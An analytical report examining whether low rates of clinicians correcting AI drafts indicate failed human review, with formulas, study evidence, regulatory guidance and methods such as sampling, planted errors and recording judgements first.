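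When participants weren't told the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They rated the AI abstracts as more readable and edited readable text less, while their trust in AI made little difference. Fluent writing may therefore reduce editing even among people who don't trust AI, which is a concern if a medical draft is fluent but wrong. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more than the human ones.

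### Correcting what is there and missing what isn't

An older experiment suggests that prefilled text affects additions more than corrections. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 18 clinicians, most of them still in medical school, marked the medical terms in hospital notes and gave each a standard label. In some notes, the software had already marked and labelled many of the terms, and the clinicians could accept, change or delete each suggestion.

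The clinicians corrected most of the wrong labels, and the median clinician left only 17% unchanged. But they marked fewer of the terms for which the software had made no suggestion, with a median of 58%, compared with 74% among clinicians who received no suggestions. The comparison group had only three people, but the result is consistent with the clinicians' own earlier work, in which all but one of those who received suggestions had marked a larger share of such terms.

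None of the participants noticed the change, and all of them said in a survey afterwards that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to mark. Fatigue doesn't explain this well, because the suggestions left them with less work. It seems more likely that the marked terms drew their attention away from the rest. A detection rate based only on the wrong labels would not have shown the problem.

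AI-written notes could have the same effect, and *For the record* reports that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. But prefilled text doesn't always stop people from adding their own. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 AI-written notes, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. They may have expected gaps, since a recording can't include findings that nobody says aloud. The study doesn't show how much the edited notes still left out.

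Design can explain some low editing, because people given a draft often keep text they wouldn't have written and may overlook what it leaves out. It is less clear how much design matters in an ordinary clinic, because the three experiments took place outside routine care and none compared a screen that sends a draft in one click to one that requires an extra step.

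## Does a low correction rate show that human review has failed?

A low correction rate doesn't by itself show that human review has failed. Careful reviewers of an accurate system and inattentive reviewers of a poor one can produce the same rate. To tell them apart, we need to know how often the output is wrong, or at least how often a competent reviewer would have disagreed with it. The British and Dutch data protection authorities treat routine agreement as a reason to examine a review process more closely, and a low correction rate alone justifies little more than that.

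### How the same rate can hide different error rates

Reviewers correct some of the outputs that are wrong, and they also change some that were fine. The correction rate therefore depends on three other quantities:

- *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change needlessly.

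A share *e* of all outputs is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *d* of those. The remaining 1 − *e* are right, and reviewers change a share *f* of those. The correction rate *c* is the sum of the two:

*c* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Patients are affected by the share of outputs released with an error, which differs from the correction rate and equals *e* × (1 − *d*). The table compares two hypothetical clinics, each with reviewers who needlessly change 1% of correct outputs.

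| | Accurate AI, careful reviewers | Poor AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs (*e*) | 2% | 10% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 100% | 20% |
| Correction rate (*c*) | 2.98% | 2.9% |
| Errors released per 100 outputs | 0 | 8 |

An analyst would need hundreds of thousands of outputs from each clinic to tell the two correction rates apart, and even then the difference would not help anyone judge safety.

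A low correction rate also sets no upper limit on how often the AI is wrong. Rearranging the formula gives *e* = (*c* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). If reviewers change 3% of outputs and *f* is still 1%, the error rate depends only on *d*, the share of errors they catch.

| Detection rate | Wrong outputs | Errors released per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0 |
| 50% | 4% | 2 |
| 20% | 11% | 8 |
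| 5% | 50% | 48 |
| 3% | 100% | 97 |

A 3% correction rate is therefore compatible with software that is always wrong. We would rule that out only because nobody would expect a clinic to keep using such software. If reviewers caught a third of the errors, as doctors did in the simulated inbox, about 6% of outputs would be wrong and 4% would go out with an error.

If we know *f*, the correction rate sets a lower limit on the share of outputs that are wrong, which is 2% in this example. Without *f*, there is no lower limit either, because all of the changes could be needless.

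The formula also leaves out edits that change a wrong output without fixing it, which were common in the simulated inbox. If the careless reviewers in the first table adjusted the greeting in 40% of the wrong drafts they fail to correct, their correction rate would rise from 2.9% to 6.1%, but they would still release 8 errors per 100 drafts.

People who treat the correction rate as the AI's error rate assume that reviewers catch every error and never make a needless change. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly this assumption. It presents a method for choosing which AI answers to send to an "editor", who can be a human expert or a stronger AI system. The method learns from past edits which answers the editor is likely to change, and it counts an answer as correct if the editor confirms it.

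Treating uncorrected answers as confirmed may be reasonable if the reviewer is much more capable than the system that wrote them. With an ordinary busy reviewer, it could make matters worse. If doctors regularly miss a certain kind of mistake, a method that learns from their reviews would record the answers containing it as confirmed and learn to send fewer like them for review.

### When a model improves and the rate falls

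Hospitals often track the correction rate over time, but a falling rate is as ambiguous as a low one. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors and change 1% of the correct drafts. The correction rate is 5.9%, and 5 errors per 100 drafts get through. After an update, the rate drops to about 3%. The model may have improved so that only 4% of its drafts are wrong, with reviewers still catching half of the errors, so 2 per 100 drafts get through. Or the model may be no better and reviewers now catch only a fifth of its errors, so 8 get through.

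Both changes can happen together and cancel out. If the update halves the error rate to 5% and reviewers respond by approving everything unread, 5 errors per 100 still get through. Patients are no safer, even though the hospital has a better model and its correction rate has fallen to zero.

As errors become rare, reviewers may also grow complacent and catch a smaller share of them. Psychologists have found that people in visual search tasks miss a target more often when it seldom appears. This is only indirect evidence about reviewing AI drafts, because looking for an object in a picture is quite different from noticing a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph.

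Reviewers could also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are just as attentive. Suppose something looks odd in 80% of wrong drafts and in 5% of correct ones. If 20% of all drafts are wrong, an odd-looking draft has an 80% chance of being wrong, and a sensible doctor will change it. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 14%, and a doctor who has learned from experience that most odd-looking drafts are correct may let it go. Checking the chart would be better, since even a 14% chance of a serious mistake justifies a minute's work, but a doctor with 40 messages to answer may not have time.

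### How often would doctors have disagreed?

The formula treats every output as either right or wrong, but doctors often disagree about what to do. We can therefore also judge a correction rate by comparing it with the expected disagreement, which is the share of cases in which a competent person working without the AI would have chosen differently from the AI.

Insulin pumps are a good example because doctors adjust them often and have few firm rules to follow. Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes*, gave 26 physicians from 16 centres the same three weeks of pump and blood sugar data for 15 patients. Each physician proposed changes to three settings: the background dose, the dose for a given amount of carbohydrate, and the extra dose for bringing down high blood sugar. The researchers then checked, for each pair of physicians and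 each hour of the day, whether both would raise the insulin, lower it or leave it alone.

| What the two physicians proposed | Share of comparisons, depending on the setting |
|---|---|
| The same direction, or no change from either | 41–45.5% |
| A change from one and no change from the other | 45–47% |
| Opposite directions | 9.5–12% |

Two people picking at random from three equally likely options would agree 33% of the time, so the physicians agreed only somewhat more often than chance. Colleagues at the same centre agreed about half the time, and seniority made no difference. When 17 physicians from 11 countries did a similar exercise with finger-prick readings, they agreed on direction in 50 to 54% of comparisons.

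With this much disagreement, no single recommendation could match what nearly every doctor would have chosen. Suppose a program always recommended the direction most popular among the 26 physicians, and a share *m* of them favoured it. The chance that two physicians both favoured it is about *m*², which can't be higher than the rate at which two physicians agree. If they agree 45% of the time, *m* can't average much more than two thirds. So if the physicians accepted 99% of the program's recommendations, they would be accepting a direction they wouldn't have chosen themselves in roughly three cases out of ten.

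A real program would probably do worse than this ideal one. Nimri and colleagues also tested an automated adviser, Advisor Pro, which agreed with the physicians in 41.5 to 48% of comparisons, about as often as the physicians agreed with each other. The physicians didn't see its advice, so the study doesn't show how much of it they would have accepted.

These figures may overstate how much the physicians disagreed. If one physician slightly raised a setting for the whole night and another left it alone, they counted as disagreeing for every hour, although they differed on only one decision. The physicians also worked from a printout and couldn't ask the patient anything. But two physicians counted as agreeing even if one raised a dose by 5% and the other by 30%.

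Doctors may agree more about hospital doses than about pump settings, so we can't subtract these percentages from the 99% adoption rate in the hospital insulin trial. But that rate doesn't mean that 99% of physicians would have reached the same dose independently. We should also expect a lot of disagreement about replies to patients, as the study by Seegmiller and colleagues showed.

### Several answers may be acceptable

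A defender of human review could reply that a doctor can responsibly approve a recommendation without preferring it. If a small dose increase and no change are both reasonable, a doctor who would have left the dose alone can accept the increase without making a mistake.

There is some evidence that a low correction rate can reflect agreement with the recommendations. In *Assessing physicians’ agreement and the completeness of the decision aid ‘arriba Diabetes’*, physicians considered the software's advice on how intensively to treat a patient's diabetes appropriate in 87% of consultations (95% confidence interval 80.4% to 91.8%). They disagreed in 19 of the 152 consultations and gave their own judgment in 13 of those. In eight of the 13, the difference was small and they still thought the recommended blood sugar range was suitable. In the other five, they would have put the patient in a different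 treatment category.

This decision was much coarser than setting a pump hour by hour, so part of the gap between 87% and 45% comes from the task. Physicians who judge a recommendation in front of them may also be more generous than those who start with a blank form. Still, "is this appropriate?" should get more agreement than "what would you do?", and approving AI advice is closer to the first question.

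Patient outcomes also support this. The review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes a six-month randomised trial of automated insulin advice for 122 people with pumps and continuous glucose monitors. Time in the target blood sugar range with the automated advice was non-inferior to that with intensive adjustment by physicians. If doctors and software often disagree about the direction of an adjustment but get similar results, many of their disagreements probably matter little. However, an average can hide bad individual decisions, and a poor adjustment may do less harm when someone revises the settings again a few weeks later.

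The reply therefore seems right about safety in many cases. But in about one in ten comparisons in the pump study, one physician raised insulin and another lowered it for the same patient at the same hour. Some of those changes may have been too small to matter, but it seems unlikely that both directions were equally good every time.

Correcting only bad recommendations also gives the software more influence than the approval rate suggests. When several doses are acceptable, the AI picks one and the doctor only rules out the bad ones. The eye doctor in *Editing with AI* reviewed this way when he let the AI's hair-washing advice stand. His patients got the AI's advice, though his own would have been just as defensible.

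So a correction rate should be compared with how often reviewers would find the AI's answer unacceptable, not with how often they would have answered differently. Suppose doctors working alone would differ from the AI in 50 of 100 cases but, on reflection, would find its answer unacceptable in only 10. Excellent review could then produce a correction rate of 10%, while a rate of 1% would mean the doctors had approved at least nine answers they should have rejected by their own standards.

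### The 5% rule

Some guides for organisations use a simpler test and treat an override rate below about 5% as a warning that people are rubber-stamping the AI's output. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* gives this figure for settings "where some disagreement is expected". It adds that a low rate could also mean the AI is highly accurate, and recommends comparing the rate with a baseline from the start of deployment.

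Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations, uses the same figure. Its web page on overriding clinical AI says that a rate below 5% could indicate automation bias, though a table on the page limits this to "complex tasks". The company appears to have taken the figure from *The Physician AI Handbook*, while ThinkTech gives no source for the figure. Neither guide presents data showing that reviewers with rates below 5% miss more errors than those with higher rates, so the threshold looks like a rule of thumb of unclear origin.

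The formula shows how badly a fixed threshold can perform. All of the reviewers in this table would be working with different systems.

| Wrong outputs | Detection rate | Needless changes | Correction rate | Below 5%? | Errors released per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 1% | 3.0% | Yes | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | 1% | 6.7% | No | 24 |
| 10% | 0% | 6% | 5.4% | No | 10 |

A rule that treats a low correction rate as failed review would flag the only group of reviewers who catch every error, because they have few errors to correct. It would pass a group that misses most errors but sees so many that it still makes frequent corrections. It would also pass a group that catches no errors but often changes the wording, since those changes count as corrections.

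Real studies also give reason to doubt the rule. It would have flagged the nurses who used insulin software in the LOGIC-2 trial, although their patients did better than those whose nurses chose doses without it. It would not have flagged the doctors in the simulated inbox study, who missed most of the errors.

A threshold could also do harm if managers turned it into a target. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers already correct all of them. To reach a 5% correction rate, they would have to change about 3 correct outputs in every 100. If the outputs were insulin doses, some of those changes would make the dose worse.

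ThinkTech's suggested baseline is better than a fixed number because it allows for differences between tasks, but it relies on reviewers being most vigilant at the beginning. New users may also reject good advice because they don't yet know the system, in which case a later fall in overrides could be an improvement. At the Penda clinics in Kenya, clinicians who had just received AI Consult hardly responded to its serious warnings, so their first weeks would have been a poor baseline for careful review.

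A figure of 5% might still be useful to a hospital that had tested its own system and found, say, that 15% of outputs needed correction. A correction rate of 4% would then be clear evidence that reviewers were missing most of the errors. But that conclusion would depend almost entirely on the 15% found in the hospital's own test.

### How regulators treat routine agreement

UK and EU data protection law places special conditions on decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A drafted reply to a patient may not be such a decision, but a decision about access to treatment can be. An organisation that says a human makes these decisions therefore has to show that the human does more than approve the software's output.

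The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* that a decision may effectively count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its output. The ICO has held this view since at least 2019, when Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* described the same test.

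Agreement alone doesn't meet that test. Reviewers who approve 99% of outputs can defend themselves with evidence that they looked at each one properly. The ICO also tells organisations to analyse how often reviewers accepted or rejected outputs, and why. It adds that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can see only the data the AI used, because the review is partly meant to consider what the software left out.

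The ICO is revising its guidance after a change in the law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its new draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), explains that a human involved in a decision should:

- review it at a point when the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
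- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. The draft doesn't give an override rate that would make a review meaningful or meaningless.

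One of the draft's examples shows that a reviewer can agree with the system and still be meaningfully involved. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager acts on the flag, but the ICO still counts this as a human decision.

The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

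EPIC, an American privacy group unrelated to the health-record company Epic, objects that the guidance leaves a loophole, since a human could press a button while the software makes every decision that matters. The ICO's criteria seem to exclude this, because someone who only presses a button isn't assessing anything. But the objection has some force in practice, because an organisation can easily produce training certificates and a written policy, and it is hard to prove that a reviewer wasn't thinking.

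The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives override counts a similar role. The consultation draft of its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes counting how often reviewers reject an algorithm's output as a simple first test of whether their involvement is meaningful. The draft calls the count "a starting point for further investigation" and sets no threshold. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, after a public consultation described in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The final text also includes override rates among the measures for ongoing monitoring, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

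The Dutch draft includes a case in which a low correction rate did indicate a problem. Public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into profiles, and staff could correct the result. Their handbook said the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overruled the algorithm. Doing so seemed risky, so nobody could have told from a count of overrides whether staff agreed with the profiles or were afraid to change them.

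The case also suggests that monitoring reviewers can change their correction rate. The Dutch authority warns that being watched may make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. A hospital could therefore lower its override rate just by announcing that it tracks each doctor's overrides, or raise it if doctors believe that managers want more disagreement.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse an output. The stated aim of this human oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The article doesn't set a minimum share of cases in which overseers must disregard or reverse the output.

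These legal tests mostly concern whether a person had a real chance to affect the decision, so passing them doesn't guarantee that the person catches mistakes. The careless reviewers in the first table could be well trained, have full authority to change any output, and look at every one, and still release 8 errors in every 100.

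## Which tests can tell the explanations apart?

No single test separates every explanation for a low correction rate, but several together can rule most of them in or out. Researchers can check a random sample of released outputs to see whether errors are getting through, and plant errors to measure how many reviewers catch. They can also ask reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the AI's, then measure how often the AI changes it. To find out why reviewers miss errors, researchers also need to vary the screen or the workload at random.

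### Checking a random sample

Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies in a month, and an independent clinician checks a random 200 against the patients' records. The sample has to include unedited replies, because an error the doctor missed won't appear in the edit log. If doctors make few edits because the drafts are accurate, the clinician should find few errors. The clinician should find more if doctors are too trusting, too tired or discouraged from editing by the interface, but this test won't show which of these is the cause.

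The clinician should also check the AI's original drafts, since the released replies contain only the errors that doctors missed. If the 200 drafts had 10 errors and 4 remained in the replies, the doctors caught 60% of them. A clinic can't calculate this percentage if it deletes its drafts.

Checking only the final product can show that people missed some AI errors, but not what share they caught. In a news organisation's review, described in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an editor looked for errors in scripts that journalists had written with an AI tool and already filmed. From talking to the journalists, the editor judged that the AI had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones. The journalists had let these errors through, but the count leaves out any they had fixed.

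The main drawback is cost. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016), a paper on finding mistakes in databases, notes that errors are rare and that checking a sample perfectly may cost more than the answer is worth. If 2% of replies contain a serious error, a sample of 200 will turn up about four, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 replies.

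Reviewers also disagree, so some records need two reviewers. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for comparing weekend and weekday hospital care, assigned 4,000 patient records to 80 reviewers. It assigned 800 of those records to two reviewers each to measure agreement, so each reviewer had 60 records to read.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

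Reviewers miss errors too, but adding a second reviewer lets us estimate how many they miss. The mathematician George Pólya described the method in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). Ecologists call it capture–recapture because they estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Say one reviewer finds 12 errors in a set of replies, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the total is about 20. Together the two found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so both missed about 4. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) gives the total as roughly *a* × *b* / *c*, where the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common.

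The doctor who sent the replies can serve as one of the two reviewers. If an auditor separately reads the same drafts and finds 10 errors, 6 of which the doctor had corrected, the doctor's detection rate is about 60%.

The formula assumes that the two reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, a misspelt drug name is easy for both to find, and a missing question about pregnancy may be hard for both. Suppose there are 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer will find about 20 errors, with about 16 in common, so the formula gives a total of 24 or 25 instead of 40. The overlap is large because both reviewers found mostly the same easy errors, but under the formula's assumptions it would mean that they had found nearly everything.

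*Hazards of optimal proofreading* calculates the effect of assuming that all errors are equally easy to find. In one plausible case, the true number of remaining errors was 22 times the estimate. The same assumption would make the doctor's detection rate look too high.

The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to computer-checked mathematics, describes how ecologists overcount animals when a faulty genetic test makes one animal look like two. Two reviewers might likewise describe one error so differently that an analyst counts it twice. In the example above, missing one match would cut the overlap from 6 to 5 and raise the estimate from 20 to 24.

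Software engineers have long used the method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for a suitable estimate. A clinic with two inspectors should probably treat the result as a lower limit on the number of errors, provided someone has matched the two lists carefully.

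### Planting errors

Planted errors avoid this problem, because the researchers know how many there are. Airports have used the technique for years. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. The officer then learns that the threat was fake and checks the bag again without the image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million threats that software had planted in about 2.9% of bags at one European airport over four years. Officers who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, so the planted threats did measure some real detection ability. But officers caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, perhaps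 because some planted images look artificial. Their hit rate also rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the officers had improved or had come to recognise the images.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that a hospital add a small but medically important mistake to about one in every thousand AI-drafted emails to patients. If a doctor tried to send one of these emails, the system would block it and explain the mistake. The hospital would then have to restore the original draft.

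The number of planted errors a clinic needs depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a detection rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

If *p* is about 80% and the clinic wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, *n* is about 62. At one planted error per thousand drafts, the clinic needs 62,000 drafts. Fifty doctors who each handle 25 drafts a day would get through them in about ten weeks, but one doctor would need about ten years. The clinic can therefore estimate the group's detection rate fairly quickly, but not an individual's.

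Comparing individuals takes even more test cases. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted threats per officer before 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. They recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 80% took an average of 214 planted threats.

If the correction rate is low because the drafts are good, doctors should catch most of the planted errors. If it is low because doctors have stopped checking, they will miss many. Fatigue should make them miss more as a shift goes on, as happened in an airport study described in *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA. Under a high workload, officers' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift continued.

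Planted errors show what share of errors doctors catch, which is a missing number in the correction-rate formula. They don't show on their own how often real drafts are wrong. Suppose doctors catch 60% of planted errors, and a sample review finds that they needlessly change 1% of good drafts. A correction rate of 5% then implies that about 7% of drafts are wrong. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. For example, planting only wrong doses doesn't show whether doctors notice missing warnings.

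The method also has risks. If the block fails, a patient receives dangerous advice that the hospital wrote on purpose. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend the drills when a message is urgent, and where a mistake could be catastrophic, they would run drills only in training exercises. They also warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.

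Drills can also change the behaviour they measure. Airports plant threats partly because people tend to miss rare targets, so a clinic that plants many errors may have more vigilant doctors than one that plants none. The extra vigilance is good for patients, but it makes the drill results overstate how well doctors check when no drills are running.

### Recording the person's judgement first

Researchers can record a doctor's judgement before showing the AI's recommendation, to find out whether a doctor who accepts it would have reached the same conclusion alone. Doctors who use an accurate AI well should switch to its answer mostly when it is right, while doctors who defer to it should switch about as often when it is wrong.

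In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees at a Seoul hospital to diagnose 100 eardrum images. Three months later, the same participants diagnosed the images again with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen. The system got the main diagnosis right in 95 of the images.

Of the 1,300 first diagnoses, 499 differed from the AI's. The table shows what happened to those cases in the second session.

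| Second diagnosis | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI's | 395 (79.2%) | 379 (95.9%) |
| Did not match the AI's | 104 (20.8%) | 33 (31.7%) |

Participants were usually right to accept the AI's diagnosis and wrong to reject it. Professors' accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7%, and junior residents' from 54.4% to 86.6%. Without these results, a log of the second session alone would have shown an override rate of about 11%, which could suggest careless deference.

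The clinicians also seem to have told good advice from bad. Judging from the published counts, when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 84 to 87% of cases where it was right and 25 to 33% of cases where it was wrong. Clinicians who simply deferred to the AI would have switched at similar rates in both. The second range is based on few cases, though, because the AI was wrong on only five images.

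The three-month gap weakens the comparison, since people don't always give the same answer twice. In 33 of the 46 diagnoses that went from right to wrong, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so it can't have caused the change. Some apparent acceptances may also be clinicians changing their minds for other reasons. The researchers also left out any image on which two specialists disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases for both the clinicians and the AI.

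Asking for both judgements in one sitting would reduce this noise, but people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. Doctors would also save little time by using the AI's draft if they had to write their own reply before seeing it. A clinic could limit the extra work by doing this for a small random sample of messages and asking only for a one-line plan, such as "stop the tablets and come in today".

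### Scores for appropriate reliance

When people record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can measure how often they switch to the AI's answer separately from how often they agree with it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated or real AI system, and then made a final decision. The final decisions of radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the AI in 71% of cases, and those of orthopaedic doctors reading spinal X-rays agreed in 72%. But the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, compared with 19% for the orthopaedic doctors.

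Campagner and colleagues sort decisions into eight patterns, according to whether the first judgement, the AI and the final decision were each right (1) or wrong (0). Four of the patterns cover cases in which one of the two was right at first and the other was wrong:

| Pattern | What happened |
|---|---|
| 011 | The doctor was wrong and switched to the AI's right answer. |
| 010 | The doctor was wrong and rejected the AI's right answer. |
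| 101 | The doctor was right and rejected the AI's wrong answer. |
| 100 | The doctor was right and switched to the AI's wrong answer. |

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, combine the patterns into one score for appropriate reliance:

(*N*011 + *N*101 + *N*001 + *N*000↓ + *N*111↑) / *N*

Each term in brackets is the number of cases with that pattern, and *N* is the total number of cases. The arrows apply to cases where the doctor and the AI agreed throughout. These cases count only if the doctor's confidence fell when both were wrong or rose when both were right.

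Across six sets of cases with more than 300 clinicians, the average score was 0.28, which the paper rates as "poor". When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Rejecting correct advice was a bigger problem than following wrong advice. This is evidence against assuming that people always defer to AI, but clinicians in these experiments had to commit to an answer first. The AI was also right only 70 to 80% of the time, so they had more reason to reject its advice than the ear doctors in Seoul did.

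The score can be misleading. Suppose a doctor and the AI are both right in 90 of 100 cases, and the doctor is already certain in those 90. In the other 10 they disagree, and the doctor makes the right choice every time. The doctor has made no mistakes, but the score is 0.10 because the doctor's confidence had no room to rise. The paper rates that score as "insufficient".

The score also depends on how researchers calculate it. Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17 and Campagner and colleagues report 0.52 for what appears to be the same study of 21 clinicians reading 20 heart tracings. The study doesn't seem to have recorded confidence, so the researchers may have handled the missing ratings differently in the two papers. Two separate figures, one for how often doctors followed right advice and one for how often they followed wrong advice, would be clearer than either score.

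Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, have a broader objection. They argue that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance miss much of what makes a clinical tool useful, for four reasons:

- Clinicians can follow part of a recommendation or take an idea from it, which a count of acceptances and rejections leaves out.
- In an experiment the AI gives a second opinion on demand, but in a hospital its advice may arrive after the doctor has already placed the order.
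- The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis might still prompt a test that helps the patient.
- Clinicians find uses that nobody planned, such as showing an AI explanation to a patient or a colleague.

They want researchers to keep using these measures, but in more realistic settings. They are right that a tool can have a poor reliance score and still be worth having, but a tool's usefulness doesn't show whether its users catch its mistakes. Doctors using a drafting tool could save an hour a day and explain things more kindly while still sending out wrong doses.

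### Learning from accidental faults

A software fault can create a natural experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied one at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, staff who decided whether to investigate a call saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's public records. The highest-risk cases were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the scores.

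The researchers recalculated what the scores should have been. If staff had followed the software blindly, they would have treated cases with the same displayed score alike, whether or not it was correct. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had underestimated and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. The staff therefore seem to have been right not to rely on the displayed score alone.

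They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

This was a simple statistical score, and the staff were well placed to check it because they had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the software arrived. A doctor who sees only an AI summary of a chart has fewer ways to notice a mistake.

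A hospital could run the same analysis after finding a fault in its software, such as one that made it read patients' weights from an outdated field. The analysis costs little and exposes nobody to new risks. But the hospital can't choose when a fault occurs or what kind of error it causes, and it needs records of what the software displayed and what it should have displayed.

### Varying the conditions and logging the checks

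The tests so far are better at showing whether people miss errors than why they miss them. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one condition at random and keep the drafts the same. For example, a clinic could randomly open half its replies with the draft already in the reply box and the other half with a blank box beside the draft. If doctors catch more errors with the blank box, having the draft as the default was part of the problem. Hunter and colleagues propose a related experiment that varies whether the system suggests following the AI by default.

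To test for fatigue, a clinic could shuffle the order of non-urgent messages or give randomly chosen doctors a lighter inbox for a week, since deliberately overloading doctors would be hard to justify. To test for deference, it could tell some doctors that managers won't see who overrode the software. In both tests, the clinic should measure the detection rate rather than the number of edits.

Logs of how long people spent and what they opened are easier to get, because the software already collects them. If a doctor approves a new dose without opening the medication list or the latest kidney test, that is some evidence that nobody checked the dose. But the doctor may remember the test result from that morning, and opening a page doesn't prove that anyone read it.

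Decision time is an even weaker guide. In Yi and colleagues' study, the median diagnosis took three seconds both with and without the AI, although the AI's advice greatly changed clinicians' decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. Logs can record some verification, but a doctor can doubt a draft without opening anything, or check it thoroughly and still send it.

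### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what results to expect if each explanation is the main cause of a low correction rate. Several explanations can be true at once, so real results will be less clear-cut.

| Explanation | Sample of released outputs | Planted errors | Judgement recorded first | Randomised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is accurate and people check it | Few errors, even in unedited outputs | People catch most of them | People switch mainly when the AI is right | Little effect |
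| People trust the AI and check less | Errors remain wherever the AI was wrong | People who report more trust miss more | People switch almost as often when the AI is wrong | Telling people how often the AI is wrong raises detection |
| People are tired | More errors late in a shift | People miss more late in a shift | People switch to wrong answers more often late in a shift | A lighter workload raises detection |
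| The screen discourages changes | More errors where editing takes more steps | People notice some errors but leave them in | People release answers they would not have chosen | An easier edit or a different default raises detection |
| People defer to rank, rules or legal risk | More errors where overriding needs a justification | People report errors in private but don't correct them | People keep their own view but release the AI's answer | Hiding overrides from managers raises detection |
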